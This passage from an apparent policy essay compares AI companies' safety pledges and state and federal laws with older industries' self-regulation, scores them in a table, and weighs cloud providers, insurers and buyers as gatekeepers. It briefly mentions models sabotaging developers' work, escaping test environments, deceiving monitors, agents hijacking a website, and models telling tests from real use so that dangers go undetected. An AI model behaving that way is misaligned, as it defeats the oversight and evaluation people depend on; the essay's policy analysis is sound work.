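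House members of both parties support the FRONTIER Act, which would require AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside their development teams. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs it too. The act would add the independent access that current pledges lack. But a federal law could weaken oversight if it replaced stricter state laws.

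The threat is stronger in California. On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 to strengthen SB 53, with the Assembly's speaker as a co-author, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A second bill, SB 27, would limit the computing power companies could use for AI research and set minimum spending on safety. It could also lead to limits on how fast AI capabilities advance. Bonta and a state senator have proposed "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. These appear to be part of the same bill. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers also want to station independent safety auditors inside AI companies.

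Many proposed requirements for outside audits never become law. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required them yearly. Legislators added an outside-audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but called for a stronger SB 53 after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mission Local. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a different governor will decide on the new bills.

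### Scoring the commitments

The table applies the six markers from the older industries to company frameworks, joint pledges and legal duties. Each score is based on one piece of evidence.

| Marker | Company frameworks | Joint pledges | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome | Weak: Anthropic set and judged its own goal for finding jailbreaks | Weak: the main score for the 2023 pledge counts what companies published | Weak: California's first yearly summary of incidents isn't due until 2027 |
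| Outside verification | Partial: METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, using access the company granted | Promised: companies are due to appoint auditors by the end of December | Promised: Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| Penalty used | No: four companies weakened pause promises without one | No: xAI joined the 2026 accord after missing its Seoul deadline | Not yet: California's suit against OpenAI began only in November |
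| Gatekeeper | None required: each company decides whether to release its models | None required: the 2026 accord relies on companies' own auditors and boards | None required: SB 53 puts duties only on developers |
| Standing threat | Yes: California can sue a company that breaks its framework | Moderate: the FTC can punish deceptive promises | Yes, but contested: a federal task force can challenge state laws |
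| Costs hard to undo | Few: Anthropic replaced its pause promise by publishing a new version | Few: the accord has no penalty for leaving | Some: a state would have to repeal its law, but companies can rewrite their frameworks |

The commitments score best on the standing threat of regulation, which helps explain why companies keep making them. But a threat alone didn't make the older programmes work. Independent checks and penalties seemed to matter more, and the commitments score much lower on those.

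Verification scores may soon improve. If all six signatories of the White House accord appoint competent auditors by New Year and let them publish their findings, joint pledges will go well beyond the 2023 version. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures, including a duty to fix the faults they find. Peach Bottom likewise changed little in response to INPO's bad grades until the federal regulator closed the plant.

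Legal duties look the most durable because a company can't cancel them on its own, but they are not yet much more demanding than the voluntary frameworks. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, while stricter proposals failed. Writing existing practice into law may preserve weak commitments as well as strong ones, but it also covers companies that never volunteered, which reduces free riding.

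A framework with a low score may still have achieved something. Anthropic pays to run classifiers on the conversations it checks, and OpenAI added costly protections when it rated Astra Critical. But Responsible Care's contrasting results on accidents and pollution suggest that voluntary measures work best against harms that companies suffer themselves.

AI could harm both the companies that develop it and outsiders. A model that sabotages its developer's work hurts the developer directly. A model that helps a stranger make a weapon mostly hurts other people, although the developer could face ruinous lawsuits if investigators traced the attack back to its model. If AI follows the chemical industry's pattern, companies will work harder on dangers to themselves. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons are some evidence against that prediction, because they protect outsiders at the company's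 expense.

### Where the comparison with older industries breaks down

Nobody can measure AI safety by counting catastrophes in the way the FTC could count how many children bought adult games. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and a safeguard halves it. Ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 90% likely without the safeguard and 95% likely with it, so getting through a decade safely would be almost no evidence of whether the safeguard worked.

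Nuclear researchers got around this difficulty by counting smaller events, such as emergency shutdowns. The equivalents for AI would be escapes from test environments, break-ins and attempts to deceive monitors. SB 53 requires companies to report few of these, so they usually become public when companies choose to disclose them or journalists find out. Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. The company hadn't disclosed the incident. Requiring companies to report near misses would probably help measure safety more than another published framework would.

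AI systems are also harder to test, so even an honest, competent auditor could miss a danger. Undercover shoppers worked because a cashier couldn't tell them from ordinary children, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that an assessment made at one moment can't certify a system that changes afterwards.

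Foreign companies may not join either. Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk wants American and leading Chinese companies to test one another's models, but she expects Chinese cooperation will be hard to get. State and EU laws can cover foreign companies that sell to their residents, but they can do much less about models that anyone can download. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that "countless" such models are already available, many of them from overseas.

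In other ways AI should be easier to regulate. CSIS notes that only a handful of companies have the computing power, expertise and money to stay at the frontier, so inspectors have far fewer firms to watch than they did in the chemical industry. The companies also share a reputation to some extent. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes inquiries into several major developers as incidents accumulated. A shared reputation also gave nuclear utilities a reason to police one another, but they rarely competed for the same customers, whereas an AI company may gain when a rival has to withdraw a model.

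### Who could refuse to deal with a careless company

Cloud providers are the most obvious gatekeepers for AI, because training and running a frontier model takes enormous computing power. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were. None of the state laws that passed requires this.

The cloud providers also have mixed incentives. Google develops its own frontier models, Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI. Each would lose money by cutting off a major AI customer, just as Apple and Google would by restricting loot boxes. Refusing to serve a rival over safety could also look like an attempt to suppress competition.

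Insurers would have a clearer interest in preventing losses. An AI insurer could ask for an independent audit before offering cover, much as the nuclear industry's insurer expected plant owners to belong to INPO. But it would have no long record of losses to base its prices on, and the worst disasters could cost more than any insurer could pay. A company rich enough to pay for smaller accidents itself could also do without insurance.

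Large customers could make an audit a condition of buying, as Ford did when it required its suppliers to meet an environmental standard. Customers would probably care most about failures that affect them, such as an agent leaking their data or deleting their files. A bank has less reason to check whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. Governments also buy AI and have a broader interest in public safety, so they could ask for audits that cover both kinds of failure.

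It isn't clear whether any cloud provider, insurer or large customer has refused to deal with an AI company because it broke a safety commitment. Any of them could make the promised audits matter by refusing to deal with companies that fail. A few large buyers acting together might be enough, since AI companies can't easily replace them, but each buyer would have to give up a model that its competitors could still use.
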